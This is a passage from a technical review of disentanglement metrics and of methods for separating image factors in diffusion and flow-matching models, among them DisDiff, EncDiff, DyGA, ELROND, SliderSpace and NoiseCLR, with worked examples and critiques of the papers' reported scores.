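The disentanglement part measures whether each number, shown as a column, matters for only one factor. Numbers 1 and 3 do, so each scores 1. Number 2 splits its importance 71% to 29%. The entropy of this split is 0.86, on a scale where an even split is 1, so number 2 scores 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. The three numbers hold 25%, 35% and 40% of the total importance, and the average of their scores, weighted by these shares, is 0.70.

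Completeness is computed from the matrix's rows and measures whether each factor depends on only one number. Hue scores 0.37 and size scores 0.54, for an average of 0.46. If size depended on number 3 alone, disentanglement would rise to 1, but hue's completeness would still be 0.37. Informativeness is the predictors' error on new images, and the matrix does not contain that error.

**TAD** uses photographs with attribute labels, so it does not require a full list of factors. In the version Galperin and Köthe use, each code number is tested alone as a classifier for each of 40 facial attributes. It is scored by AUROC, the probability that a random face with the attribute ranks above a random face without it. An attribute counts if its best number has an AUROC of at least 0.75 and it shares little information with every other attribute. TAD adds up the margins between the best and second-best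 numbers, so an attribute with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.60 contributes 0.30. The total can exceed 1. Because TAD leaves out strongly correlated attributes, it does not test the cases that are hardest to separate.

### Why the scores disagree

In Shapes3D, the ten values of each hue are evenly spaced around the colour circle. Representing a full circle smoothly takes two numbers, such as horizontal and vertical position, because a single number has to jump somewhere. Galperin and Köthe found that their entropy-ordered flows, invertible generators trained to keep latent directions perpendicular in image space, store each hue as two numbers in this way.

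MIG penalises the arrangement because both numbers carry about the same amount of information about the hue. The FactorVAE score does not, because fixing the hue makes both numbers vary less, and either one correctly identifies hue as the fixed factor. DCI's disentanglement part does not penalise it either, because each number still encodes a single factor. Completeness would, but the study did not report it. The table compares the flow with three VAEs that use different penalties to encourage disentanglement.

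| Model on Shapes3D | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entropy-ordered flow | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Each score ranks a different model first. With only three or four seeds per model, small differences mean little, and β-VAE's FactorVAE score had a standard deviation of 0.15. But AnnealedVAE's drop from first on MIG to last on DCI is too large to dismiss. The scores also disagree for diffusion autoencoders. In one configuration that Rasal and colleagues tested on Shapes3D, the average FactorVAE score was 0.92 and the average MIG was 0.22.

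Some scores disagree less than others. In their earlier study, Locatello and colleagues found that MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked models similarly, and so did the FactorVAE score and a related measure, though the strength of agreement varied between datasets. None of those scores measures whether retraining would produce the same features. On celebrity faces, Galperin and Köthe got their best TAD, 1.00, with a weak orthogonality penalty, but only about 25 features recurred between runs. A penalty ten times as strong lowered TAD to 0.72 and raised the number of recurring features to about 121.

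### Reducing vectors to single numbers

Disentanglement scores are designed for codes with one number per part, but some diffusion models use a vector for each part. One way to score such a model is to run PCA separately on each part's vectors and keep only the first component, which can make the code look better or worse than it is.

Suppose one vector holds hue with a variance of 5 and size with a variance of 1, in perpendicular directions, and a second vector holds only size. Keeping only the first principal component of each vector leaves one number for hue and one for size, so the code looks perfectly disentangled. But the denoiser still receives the full vectors, so replacing the first vector changes both the hue and the size of the object.

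PCA can also discard information that the code contains. If a vector stores hue as a position on a circle, one component records only the position along a single axis, so two different hues can have the same value, which lowers informativeness. Both directions have the same variance, so the choice of axis is arbitrary and the score may change between runs. Keeping both components preserves the hue but splits it over two numbers, which lowers MIG.

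Running PCA on the concatenated vectors can also combine correlated factors, such as glasses and age, in one component, even though the model encoded them in separate vectors.

Rasal and colleagues avoid the reduction by scoring the single numbers that their encoder produces before it expands them into vectors. In one version, a separate small network expands each number, so the expansion cannot mix factors. If a shared network produced all the vectors, a good score for the numbers would not guarantee that the vectors were disentangled.

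## Training diffusion models to separate factors without labels

A pretrained diffusion model has no compact code, but an encoder trained alongside a denoiser can supply one. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that much later work builds on. A convolutional encoder reduces an image to 512 numbers, called the semantic code, and the denoiser receives this code with the noisy image and the timestep. The code sets a multiplier for each channel in layers throughout the U-Net, a technique called adaptive group normalisation. The encoder and the denoiser train together on the usual task of estimating the noise.

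A denoiser makes smaller errors if it receives information about the finished image, so the encoder learns to store information that the noise hides. The code is too small to hold every detail, and inverting the image with DDIM puts the rest into x_T. When Preechakul and colleagues kept a face's code and drew a new x_T, the same person appeared with small changes to the hair, skin and eyes. The average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.073, compared with 0.011 when they used the inverted x_T.

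This training does not encourage the encoder to store separate factors in separate numbers. Each layer of the denoiser starts by multiplying the code by a learned matrix. Suppose one encoder stores glasses and age as two numbers, while another stores their sum and difference. With different matrices, the second denoiser can behave exactly like the first, so both have the same loss. Preechakul and colleagues put no constraint on the code, to keep it as expressive as possible. To edit a face, they trained linear classifiers on labelled photographs and moved the code along a classifier's weight vector. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.925 over 40 attributes, so the code contains information about the attributes, but each classifier uses all 512 numbers.

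### DisDiff: one gradient field for each code

*DisDiff* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a pretrained denoiser and freezes it. A new encoder turns an image into a set of codes z_1, z_2, ..., usually ten vectors of 32 numbers each. A second new network, G, takes the noisy image x_t, the timestep and one code z_c, and outputs an array the size of the image, called that code's gradient field. This field is meant to approximate the gradient of log p(z_c | x_t), the direction in which to change x_t to make z_c more probable.

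By Bayes' rule, adding this gradient to the ordinary score gives the score of images that have the code z_c. For a set S of codes, DisDiff adds up their fields, so the noise estimate becomes

ε_S(x_t, t) = ε(x_t, t) − √(1 − α_t) · Σ G(x_t, z_c, t), summed over the codes c in S

The encoder and G are trained with all the codes in S so that this estimate matches the true noise. Together the fields learn to supply the information that the frozen denoiser cannot infer from x_t alone. With only one code in S, the sampler fixes a single factor and the others vary randomly. On Shapes3D, for example, it produced rooms that shared the wall colour of a chosen picture but differed in other respects.

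Adding the fields is exact only if the codes are independent given x_t, which is not generally true. For example, a noisy patch may look bright because the wall is pale or because the lighting is strong, and learning that the wall is pale makes strong lighting less likely. This may matter little in practice, because training only requires the sum of the fields to correct the noise estimate, but an individual field may not equal the gradient it is named after.

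Reconstruction alone would let factors be spread across the codes in any way, so Yang and colleagues add a disentangling loss. Each training step picks one code, c, and predicts the image twice from the same x_t, once with the frozen denoiser alone and once with the field of code c added. Each prediction takes one step instead of a full sampling run. The encoder then turns the two predictions back into codes.

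The invariant loss compares these two sets of codes. Adding the field of code c should change code c and leave the others as they were. If d_k is the distance that code k moved, the loss is

−log(exp(d_c) / Σ exp(d_k)), summed over all codes k

If three codes move by 0.2, 2.0 and 0.3, and the second is the chosen one, the loss is 0.30. If the other two had each moved by 1.0, the loss would be 0.55.

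The variant loss tests whether code c moved toward its value in the original image. For each code, it measures how much closer the added field brought the prediction's code to the original image's code. It then applies the same formula to these gains, so the chosen code should gain the most. Without this second loss, a field could satisfy the first loss by changing the wall to any colour.

In the ablation on Shapes3D, the full DisDiff method had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.723. The score fell to 0.620 without the variant loss, 0.538 without the invariant loss and 0.414 without either, so the losses account for a good part of the result. The score also depends heavily on how the losses are applied. DisDiff weights them by the squared difference between the two predicted images, so they count for more at timesteps where the code has a large effect. With a constant weight, the score was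 0.426, hardly better than with neither loss. The losses normally update only G. When Yang and colleagues let them update the encoder as well, the score fell to 0.026, which they suggest happened because the encoder failed to learn reconstruction.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, DisDiff had a TAD of 0.305, about twice the 0.155 of a diffusion autoencoder. It was barely above the 0.299 of InfoDiffusion, an earlier method that adds a mutual-information term to a diffusion autoencoder.

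### EncDiff: no special loss

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, asked whether such losses are needed. Their method, EncDiff, trains an encoder and a latent diffusion model together using only the noise-prediction loss. The encoder outputs 20 numbers. A separate small network expands each number into a 32-dimensional vector, called a concept token. The denoiser receives these tokens through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion does with the words of a prompt.

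In cross-attention, each position in the image receives a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how closely the position matches each token. A position on the floor can therefore put most of its weight on the token for floor colour and little weight on the one for wall colour. The attention maps on Shapes3D showed roughly this pattern, with different tokens active on the wall, the floor and the object.

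EncDiff scored 0.969 on Shapes3D. Replacing cross-attention with adaptive group normalisation lowered the score to 0.637. Keeping cross-attention but training a similar decoder to reconstruct the image directly, without denoising, lowered it to 0.178. Cross-attention and denoising therefore both matter, but the second comparison doesn't isolate denoising, because the replacement decoder also lacks the noisy input, U-Net encoder and skip connections.

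Cross-attention lowered DisDiff's score from 0.723 to 0.591. It probably helps EncDiff but not DisDiff because of the number of tokens. DisDiff computes each field from one code, so the attention layer has only one token, whose weight is always 1. The layer therefore cannot give different positions different information. That ability seems to be what makes cross-attention useful in EncDiff.

The design also makes mixtures of factors harder to use. In a diffusion autoencoder, a matrix can immediately recover glasses and age from their sum and difference. In EncDiff, each number first passes through its own network, so the denoiser can undo the mixture only later, by combining tokens. This favors an unmixed code during training but does not rule out a mixed one. A version whose encoder produced the vectors directly still scored 0.900, so the preference for an unmixed code does not come from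 deriving each token from a single number.

Yang and colleagues give a different explanation, based on information. An earlier method, AnnealedVAE, limits how much information its code can carry and relaxes the limit during training, so the code can represent factors one after another. Yang and colleagues argue that denoising has a similar limit, which changes with the timestep, and that training imposes this limit on the tokens. They measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a standard Gaussian and the distribution of x_{t−1} given both x_t and the clean image. This divergence grows as t falls.

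This measure is a doubtful guide to what information the tokens carry. Let b_t be the variance of x_{t−1} when x_t and x_0 are both known. For images scaled to have a variance of 1, the divergence averages −½ · log b_t per number, after correcting a sign in the published formula. Halving b_t from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore raises the average from 1.96 to 2.30. Near T, halving the step size also halves b_t, although the tokens give the denoiser no more information than before. Most of the divergence reflects how closely x_t determines x_{t−1}, and the denoiser already receives x_t.

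The researchers also varied the noise schedule, which changes how the divergence grows. Scores ranged from 0.924 to 0.969, with a spread of 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. The schedule may therefore matter a little, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the proposed limit from the effects of everything else a schedule changes. The evidence that denoising helps seems stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why it helps.

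### DyGA: pulling codes towards clusters

EncDiff's token for object colour may separate colour from shape while its representations of different colours, such as red and blue, still overlap. In *Disentangling Disentangled Representations*, Jun, Park and colleagues (2024) found such overlaps and proposed dynamic Gaussian anchoring (DyGA) to remove them. They use nearly the same architecture as EncDiff.

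After each pass through the training data, DyGA fits a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors that each token has taken. It splits clusters that are too spread out, makes some further splits at random to escape poor solutions, and drops clusters with very few members. During the next pass, it moves each vector c a little towards the mean μ of its most likely cluster:

c(new) = c + δ · (μ − c), where δ = 0.1 · exp(−r)

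Here r is the average difference between the entries of c and the cluster mean μ, relative to the entries of c. A vector whose entries differ from μ by 50% moves 6% of the way toward it. Jun and colleagues keep these shifts small because replacing every vector with its cluster mean could make the denoiser ignore the tokens.

The denoiser can also denoise without using the tokens, by relying on information from x_t, some of which passes through the skip connections. Jun and colleagues therefore switch off random channels in those connections during training, at the resolutions without cross-attention, which they call skip dropout.

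They tested both changes on MPI3D-toy, a dataset of about a million rendered images of an object in a controlled scene. The images vary in seven factors, including the object's colour, shape and size and the camera height. Anchoring alone raised DCI from 0.586 to 0.626, and skip dropout alone raised it to 0.615. Together they raised it to 0.627, so adding skip dropout to anchoring made almost no difference on this measure. The combination raised the FactorVAE score from 0.856 to 0.930, while neither change alone raised it above 0.880.

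The clusters suit these datasets unusually well. Each hue factor in Shapes3D takes ten values, so a token for hue should form groups. But age and brightness have no natural groups, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a whole number of Gaussians can only approximate a continuous attribute.

### Flow matching with a penalty on overlap

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, kept EncDiff's encoder and cross-attention but replaced the noise-prediction task. In flow matching, a straight line joins an array of noise z_0 to a compressed image z_1:

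z_s = (1 − s) · z_0 + s · z_1

The network receives z_s, the time s and the tokens, and learns to predict the velocity z_1 − z_0. To generate an image, a solver starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity from s = 0 to s = 1.

Chi and colleagues add a new penalty to the training loss, with a weight of 0.01, to reduce overlap between the parts of the predicted velocity assigned to different tokens. An extra attention step at the end of the U-Net gives each token a weight at every position, and the weights at each position again add up to 1. Multiplying the predicted velocity v by the weights of token i gives that token's component, v_i. The penalty is the average squared cosine similarity between the components of different tokens.

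For example, suppose an image has two positions with equal velocities, and there are two tokens. If each token has a weight of 0.5 at both positions, the two components are identical and their squared cosine is 1. If the first token has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second has 0.1 and 0.9, the squared cosine drops to 0.05. Because all the components are the same velocity multiplied by different non-negative weights, two components are orthogonal, with a squared cosine of zero, only when their tokens never share a position.

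That is an odd fit for many of the factors, because an object's colour, size and shape affect the same pixels, and the camera height affects every pixel. The components also sum to v whatever the weights are, so the split itself never changes the generated image. The penalty can only act indirectly, by shaping the tokens and the features that determine the weights.

Adding it still raised DCI from 0.637 to 0.710 on MPI3D-toy, from 0.946 to 0.977 on Shapes3D and from 0.448 to 0.487 on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. Replacing cross-attention with adaptive group normalisation lowered the three scores to 0.440, 0.684 and 0.308. This repeats EncDiff's finding in a different kind of model.

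Chi and colleagues argue that the deterministic paths of flow matching are a better basis for meaningful factors than the random paths of diffusion, but their results give little support for this. Without the penalty, flow matching scored slightly below EncDiff's published results on both MPI3D-toy (0.637 against 0.685) and Shapes3D (0.946 against 0.969). Any advantage the method has over EncDiff on these datasets seems to come from the penalty.

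### Reading the benchmark

Chi and colleagues collected results for the main methods. The first three columns give the disentanglement part of DCI, and the last gives Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. β-TCVAE is one of the older VAEs.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy | TAD, CelebA | Image distance, CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| β-TCVAE | 0.140 | 0.613 | 0.237 | – | – |
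| DisDiff | 0.232 | 0.723 | 0.337 | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| EncDiff | 0.279 | 0.969 | 0.685 | 0.638 | 14.8 |
| DyGA | 0.414 | 0.938 | 0.627 | 0.905 | 12.1 |
| Flow matching | 0.487 | 0.977 | 0.710 | 0.913 | 7.8 |

The improvement from DisDiff to EncDiff is far too large to be explained by chance variation in scores. Shapes3D leaves little room for improvement beyond EncDiff, and the last three methods all have FactorVAE scores of at least 0.999 on it. The methods' scores still differ on MPI3D-toy.

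Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable because many of the figures come unchanged from the original papers, which computed their scores differently. EncDiff's published score uses the single numbers that its encoder produces, while DyGA's uses vectors reduced by PCA, which can raise or lower a score. On MPI3D-toy, DyGA scored below EncDiff's published DCI of 0.685 but above Jun and colleagues' own baseline, an EncDiff-like model without their two changes, which scored 0.586. Implementation made a larger difference than method. For β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, Galperin and Köthe reported 0.42, compared with 0.613 here.

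On faces, the order of the top two methods depends on whose figures one uses. Jun and colleagues reported a TAD of 0.954 for DyGA, which would put it ahead of flow matching. A TAD near 0.9 is more modest than it sounds, because three attributes with margins of 0.3 are enough to reach it.

The disentanglement score also depends on the number of tokens, which was 20 for flow matching's entry in the table. On MPI3D-toy, which has seven factors, flow matching scored 0.282 with 5 tokens and 0.649 with 10. With 30 it reached 0.757, the best figure of all, but completeness fell from 0.609 at 10 tokens to 0.573. Several tokens may respond only to object colour, for example, which lowers completeness but not disentanglement. Chi and colleagues note that these scores don't show whether tokens duplicate each other or go unused. Someone who wants one token for each factor may therefore prefer a model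 with a lower disentanglement score.

The codes are of some use for training classifiers with few labels. Jun and colleagues introduced a test that compares the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes of 100 labelled images with that of one trained on 10,000. On Shapes3D, the classifier trained on 100 images reached 77% of the other's accuracy with codes from EncDiff, 86% with DyGA and 89% with flow matching. On MPI3D-toy, the range was 70% to 76%.

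### Recombining codes from different images

Training can also favour separate factors by requiring that codes from different images can be mixed. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, encode two images and combine their codes into a new set. For attributes such as colour, each code comes from one image or the other, so the mixture has exactly one wall colour and one shape. For objects, the method picks any codes from the two images' combined pool, because a scene can contain two red balls.

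The diffusion decoder turns the mixture into an image, which is evaluated with two losses. The first uses a separate, frozen diffusion model to measure how realistic the image is. The second encodes the image again and measures whether the result is closer to the intended mixture than to the codes of other images. Both losses update only the encoder, so the decoder cannot learn to produce plausible images from bad mixtures.

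Suppose a disc's size a and brightness b vary independently, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the code holds u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2 instead of a and b. Combining u from the disc (1, 1) with v from the disc (−1, 1) gives a disc with a size of 0 and a brightness of 2, twice the maximum, which the first loss would penalise. But if a and b are Gaussian, u and v are independent too, so every such combination looks realistic. More generally, any code with independent parts passes the test, including the nonlinear mixtures behind the impossibility result, so the method relies on the network not learning one of them.

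Jung and colleagues used the same encoder and decoder design as DisDiff and raised DCI from 0.723 to 0.837 on Shapes3D, from 0.337 to 0.458 on MPI3D and from 0.232 to 0.365 on Cars3D. Their comparison leaves out EncDiff and DyGA, which both scored higher on Shapes3D and MPI3D. In the ablation on Shapes3D, reconstruction alone scored 0.175, adding the consistency loss raised this to 0.597, and all the losses together reached 0.887.

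The mixing rule has to suit the data. When Jung and colleagues applied the rule for objects to Shapes3D, the score was 0.127, worse than with no mixing. With the right rule, the method used one code for style and the rest for objects on scenes of several objects rendered in four artistic styles. Swapping the style code gave the intended style in 96.5% of images, compared with 12.2% for the best competing method. But the user must know in advance which kinds of factor the data contain, and the researchers offer no guarantee that the method will find them.

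The assumption that any combination of factors is realistic would also hold less well for faces. Few of the people labelled blond in the celebrity photographs are men. A model that has learned this may assign a low probability to images of blond men, which would push the encoder towards storing hair colour and sex together.

Two other proposals change where the code enters. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025) trains one VAE to produce codes under a range of penalties. A strong penalty encourages disentanglement but loses detail, so a diffusion model then converts the heavily penalised code into a more informative one before decoding. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) puts the code in some coordinates of a flow's starting noise and leaves the rest random, so the flow needs no separate input for the code.

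### A new code, not the model's own

EncDiff, DyGA and the flow-matching method train the denoiser together with the encoder, so the resulting models are built to have tokens for separate factors. Finding a token that controls wall colour in one of them doesn't show that a pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion represents wall colour the same way. The pretrained model may represent it differently, or spread it over many activations that also carry other information.

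DisDiff also reveals little about how a pretrained denoiser handles individual factors, although it leaves the denoiser untouched and Yang and colleagues present it as a way to make such models more interpretable. The frozen network never receives the codes, so its noise estimate stays the same, and the fields are corrections added afterwards. The gradient that each field should approximate depends on the images, the noising process and the new encoder. With the same encoder, two pretrained denoisers with quite different internal workings would need the same fields, as long as both estimated the noise well. A clean field for wall colour therefore shows mainly that wall colour can be separated in the data.

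These methods had their clearest successes on 64-by-64-pixel images of rendered scenes, whose designers chose the factors and included every combination. Yang and colleagues warn that the factors DisDiff learns from natural images "may not be easily interpretable by humans", and suggest using CLIP to guide it. This would reintroduce some of the supervision that these methods set out to avoid, because CLIP draws on names that people have already given to things. The later paper on EncDiff also acknowledges that complex data remain difficult.

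## Semantic directions in text-to-image models and transformers

Stable Diffusion and Flux were trained on captioned pictures of almost anything, without the designer-chosen factors of Shapes3D. Their prompts select a distribution of pictures. "An image of an elf" can produce a Christmas helper or an armoured warrior, depending on the starting noise. A semantic direction can shift that whole distribution.

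Researchers can therefore also look for directions in the text embedding. The simplest method subtracts the embedding of "person" from that of "old person", but it only finds attributes that someone has already named. *SCALEX* also objects that such directions mainly reflect patterns in language and reveal little about the image model's own latent structure.

### ELROND: directions for one word

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, search the text embedding too, but they derive their directions from images. Most of their experiments use Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which has a U-Net, and a distilled version that needs only four steps. From a prompt such as "A picture of a cat", they generate 10,000 images and draw pairs at random. They add noise to the first image of a pair, let the denoiser predict the clean image P_t, and measure the squared difference between P_t and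 the second image, x_0′. They then compute the gradient of this difference with respect to e, the embedding of the word "cat":

g = 2Jᵀ(P_t − x_0′), where J = ∂P_t / ∂e

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes differences that the word's embedding does not affect. Suppose P_t and the second image differ by 0.5 in ear length and by 4 in the position of a leaf. If one number in the embedding changes ear length at a rate of 3 and has no effect on the leaf, its gradient is 2 × (3 × 0.5 + 0 × 4) = 3, with no contribution from the leaf.

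Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 gradients for each concept and decompose them with either PCA, which gives 65 to 95 components, or a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each gradient from a few entries in a learned dictionary. They edit an image by adding a multiple of one of the resulting directions to e.

They compute the gradients only at timestep T, where the prompt has the most influence. The noisy image at T contains almost nothing of the first image, so P_t is close to the average image for the prompt. Each gradient therefore mostly reflects the difference between the second image and that average. If J were the same for every pair, the covariance of the gradients would be 4JᵀΣJ, where Σ is the covariance of the image differences. To rank highly in PCA, a direction must affect the image strongly and in a way that the model's own images often vary. The pullback methods consider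 only how strongly a direction affects the image.

The main test compares the discovered directions with random ones of equal length. For each of five concepts, Skierś and colleagues generated 2,000 pairs of images, one with the added vector and one without, and measured the change with DreamSim, a perceptual distance that follows human judgements of similarity. The average distance was 0.068 to 0.095 for random directions and 0.223 to 0.288 for the discovered ones, about three times as large.

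This confirms that the model responds unevenly to its conditioning, but random vectors are a weak control. A random vector in SDXL's 2,048-dimensional embedding space has on average less than 4% of its squared length in the 77-dimensional subspace that PCA found for cats, and the gradients point, by construction, towards changes that affect the output. Like Haas and colleagues, Skierś and colleagues did not compare the directions with random mixtures of them, so the result is stronger evidence for the subspace than for the individual directions within it. The subspace is fairly stable, as two sets of gradients from separately generated images gave PCA subspaces that overlapped by 93%.

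A second experiment used a small model that generates coloured shapes, where the researchers knew which directions in the conditioning should matter. The method found the right number of dimensions for squares (3) and triangles (4), but 8 instead of 6 for circles. The two extra directions changed the image six to nine times as much as random ones, so they were not estimation errors. The model had learned to respond to inputs that correspond to no factor in the data, so a direction's effect on the output is not enough to show that it represents one.

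Skierś and colleagues checked what the directions change in SDXL by having a vision-language model rate 300 pairs of images per method. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rated the change in the concept itself at almost 4.8, and the changes in composition, background and style below 1.9. The edits thus mostly affect the target concept, such as a cat or a car, but the ratings don't show whether an edit changes one property of that concept or several. Some directions had no visible effect or produced chaotic textures, and strong edits to one word sometimes altered other subjects in the picture.

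### Straight paths in the conditioning, crooked ones in CLIP

Many methods use CLIP to find directions, and even more use it to evaluate them. Skierś and colleagues tested whether CLIP organises images as the diffusion model does. They moved the conditioning in a straight line from one concept to another, such as from "Person" to "Old person", generated an image at each point, and embedded the images with CLIP. Across 700 such trajectories, the distance between the endpoints in CLIP space was only 17% of the length of the path, and the first principal component explained 34% of the variation along it. Both figures would be 100% for a straight path.

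They conclude that the paths are strongly curved in CLIP's space. But they also report an average cosine of −0.47 between consecutive steps, which suggests that the paths are crooked rather than curved, since each step tended to reverse part of the one before. The average would be 0.95 for a semicircle divided into ten steps, and about −0.5 for steps between points drawn independently from the same distribution. The embeddings seem to jump around a weak trend, perhaps because small details change from image to image.

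The test also does not show that CLIP causes all of the bending. The diffusion model turns points on the straight line into images before CLIP receives them, and equal steps in the conditioning need not cause equal changes in the image.

Distances and angles in CLIP's space do not reliably match those in the conditioning. Two directions that are perpendicular in one may overlap in the other, and a method that searches CLIP's space cannot find variations that CLIP does not encode. CLIP scores can also be misleading when used to evaluate edits, because an edit that mixes two attributes can score well if CLIP does not distinguish them, especially if CLIP also helped to find the edit. Independent attribute classifiers, face-recognition networks and human raters are safer ways to evaluate edits, although ELROND's evaluation also includes CLIP scores.

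### SliderSpace and NoiseCLR

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 images from a prompt, embeds the predicted clean images with CLIP at each timestep, and runs PCA on the embeddings. Each principal component v is a direction in CLIP's space and cannot edit the diffusion model by itself, so the method trains a low-rank adapter for each component, which is a small addition to the weights of the cross-attention layers. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between v and the change that the adapter causes in the image's CLIP embedding. The direction is therefore built into the model's weights, and the user sets its strength with a slider.

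The method finds 64 directions in under two hours and also works on Flux Schnell, a transformer. Gandikota and colleagues take perpendicular components to guarantee that the sliders have distinct meanings. They evaluate the variety of the images but don't measure the sliders' side effects on other attributes. Images made with three random sliders differed more from one another than the base model's images did and matched the prompt about equally well, and people judged them more diverse in 72% of comparisons. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits CLIP's biases. Replacing CLIP with a face-recognition network gave finer directions for faces, so the choice of encoder partly determines which directions the method finds.

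In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) found that two of the first four SliderSpace directions for landscapes seemed to add rows to a field of grass. Perhaps perpendicular directions in CLIP's space can have similar visual effects, but imperfectly trained adapters could also explain the similarity.

ELROND did better than SliderSpace at restoring variety to the distilled model. For dogs, it lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance to SDXL's images from 50.3 to 25.1, compared with 38.3 for SliderSpace. Skierś and colleagues credit the use of the model's own gradients instead of CLIP. But ELROND reached 25.1 with the sparse autoencoder. With PCA, which SliderSpace also uses, it beat SliderSpace on only three of the five concepts, so the decomposition seems to matter as well as the gradients.

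*NoiseCLR* avoids CLIP's image space during the search. Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, learn vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives in place of a text embedding. The effect of a vector d on a noisy image is the change it causes in the noise estimate, compared with an empty prompt:

Δε = ε(x_t, d) − ε(x_t, empty)

Training makes the effects of one vector on different images more alike, and the effects of different vectors on the same image less alike. It uses about 100 unlabelled photographs and takes seven hours to learn 100 directions for faces. An edit adds a multiple of Δε to the noise estimate over a chosen range of timesteps. When Dalva and Yanardag learned only ten directions, they got broad changes such as age or a cartoon style. When they learned more, they also got changes to lipstick and eyebrows.

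They measured disentanglement by applying five edits and recording how much each one changed CLIP's probability for each of the five attributes, in percentage points. The table gives the change in the intended attribute, the largest change in any other attribute, and the average size of the changes in the other four.

| Edit applied | Intended change | Largest side effect | Average side effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
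| Moustache | +48.9 | −13.2 (child) | 6.5 |
| Child | +32.8 | −37.7 (Indian) | 16.5 |
| Indian | +29.8 | +16.1 (Asian) | 8.6 |
| Asian | +27.5 | −10.5 (Indian) | 3.4 |
| Lipstick | +11.0 | −8.9 (Indian) | 5.1 |

The intended changes average 30 points and the side effects 8, in absolute value. But the "child" edit lowered the score for "Indian" by more than it raised the score for "child". Dalva and Yanardag attribute this to biases in Stable Diffusion. CLIP's own associations could also contribute, and a test that uses only CLIP cannot separate the two. Dalva and Yanardag's contrastive loss can't prevent such mixtures, because it only requires each vector to have a consistent effect that differs from the effects of other vectors. A vector that always changes age and apparent ethnicity together can meet that requirement.

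Directions that affect the noise estimate differently can also look alike to a person. In Allada and Yanardag's comparison, the first three NoiseCLR directions for faces all seemed to add a green tie to a man. Their own method replaces latent directions with edits described in words. A vision-language model proposes the edits, an editing model tries them, and an algorithm uses CLIP to select edits that work and differ from one another. This method scored higher than both earlier methods on variety and interpretability, but several of those scores also use CLIP. Interpretability was judged using descriptions of the edits, which for this method were the same words that had produced them. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions for the other two methods afterwards.

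### Naming directions with prompts

In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) avoid having to name directions by starting from sentences. They run a prompt through a latent diffusion model and record the bottleneck activations, so each recorded point in h-space has a description. These activations also depend on the timestep and the starting noise. To reduce the effect of the timestep, they add an adapter that turns the model into a consistency model, which learns to jump from a noisy image at any timestep straight to the finished one, and they record only its first step. To reduce the effect of the noise, they compare prompts only under the same starting noise and average the differences over several noise samples.

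One experiment compared descriptions of men and women in ten professions with neutral versions that left out the words indicating sex. For pilots, the neutral description was closer to the male one in h-space, by 0.047 in cosine distance, while for teachers there was almost no difference. CLIP classified 1.7% of the images generated from the neutral pilot descriptions as female, compared with 58.3% for teachers. Across all ten professions, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.86 between the lean towards the male description and the share of images classified as female. Doctors fit this pattern less well, with 45% of images classified as female despite a moderate lean towards the male description.

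Zeng and colleagues also ran 24,700 captions of food photographs through the model and clustered the activations. A language model can summarise what the captions in each cluster share, such as square dishes or pots of soup. Adding a cluster's average activation to the bottleneck while generating "a photo of food" produced a matching picture, and adding the averages for both square dishes and pots produced a square pot. This is better evidence than the clusters alone because it shows that the activations can influence the image.

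A name obtained this way describes the prompts, but the activations may contain more. If the model draws pilots in uniform and teachers in classrooms, the difference between the activations for those prompts includes clothing and background, even if neither prompt mentions them. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example, in which the prompts for a man and a woman both produce black-and-white portraits. A colour portrait is then far from both for reasons unrelated to sex. They subtract one distance from the other to reduce such effects, but a difference in colour between the two reference portraits would remain.

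Automatic naming will also miss variations that captions rarely describe, such as a slight change in camera angle, and it can give one name to a direction that changes several things. The consistency adapter is another limitation because it changes the model under study and leaves out the later steps, where the meaning of h-space shifts.

### Where a direction can live in a transformer

Transformers have no bottleneck from which to record such activations. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the prompt affects the image in two ways. Text tokens and image tokens (one for each patch) attend to each other, and the model combines a summary of the prompt with the timestep to set the scale, shift and gating of the activations in every block, as *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. Adding the same vector to the same block may therefore have different effects at different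 timesteps.

The prompt's meaning also moves between tokens. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the first block writes it into the image tokens, and deeper layers get it mainly from tokens of the text template, not from the words that describe the picture. Early blocks determine the subject's identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine the result. If deeper layers do rely on the template tokens, editing the word "cat" in a late block could have little effect even though the model is still using the prompt.

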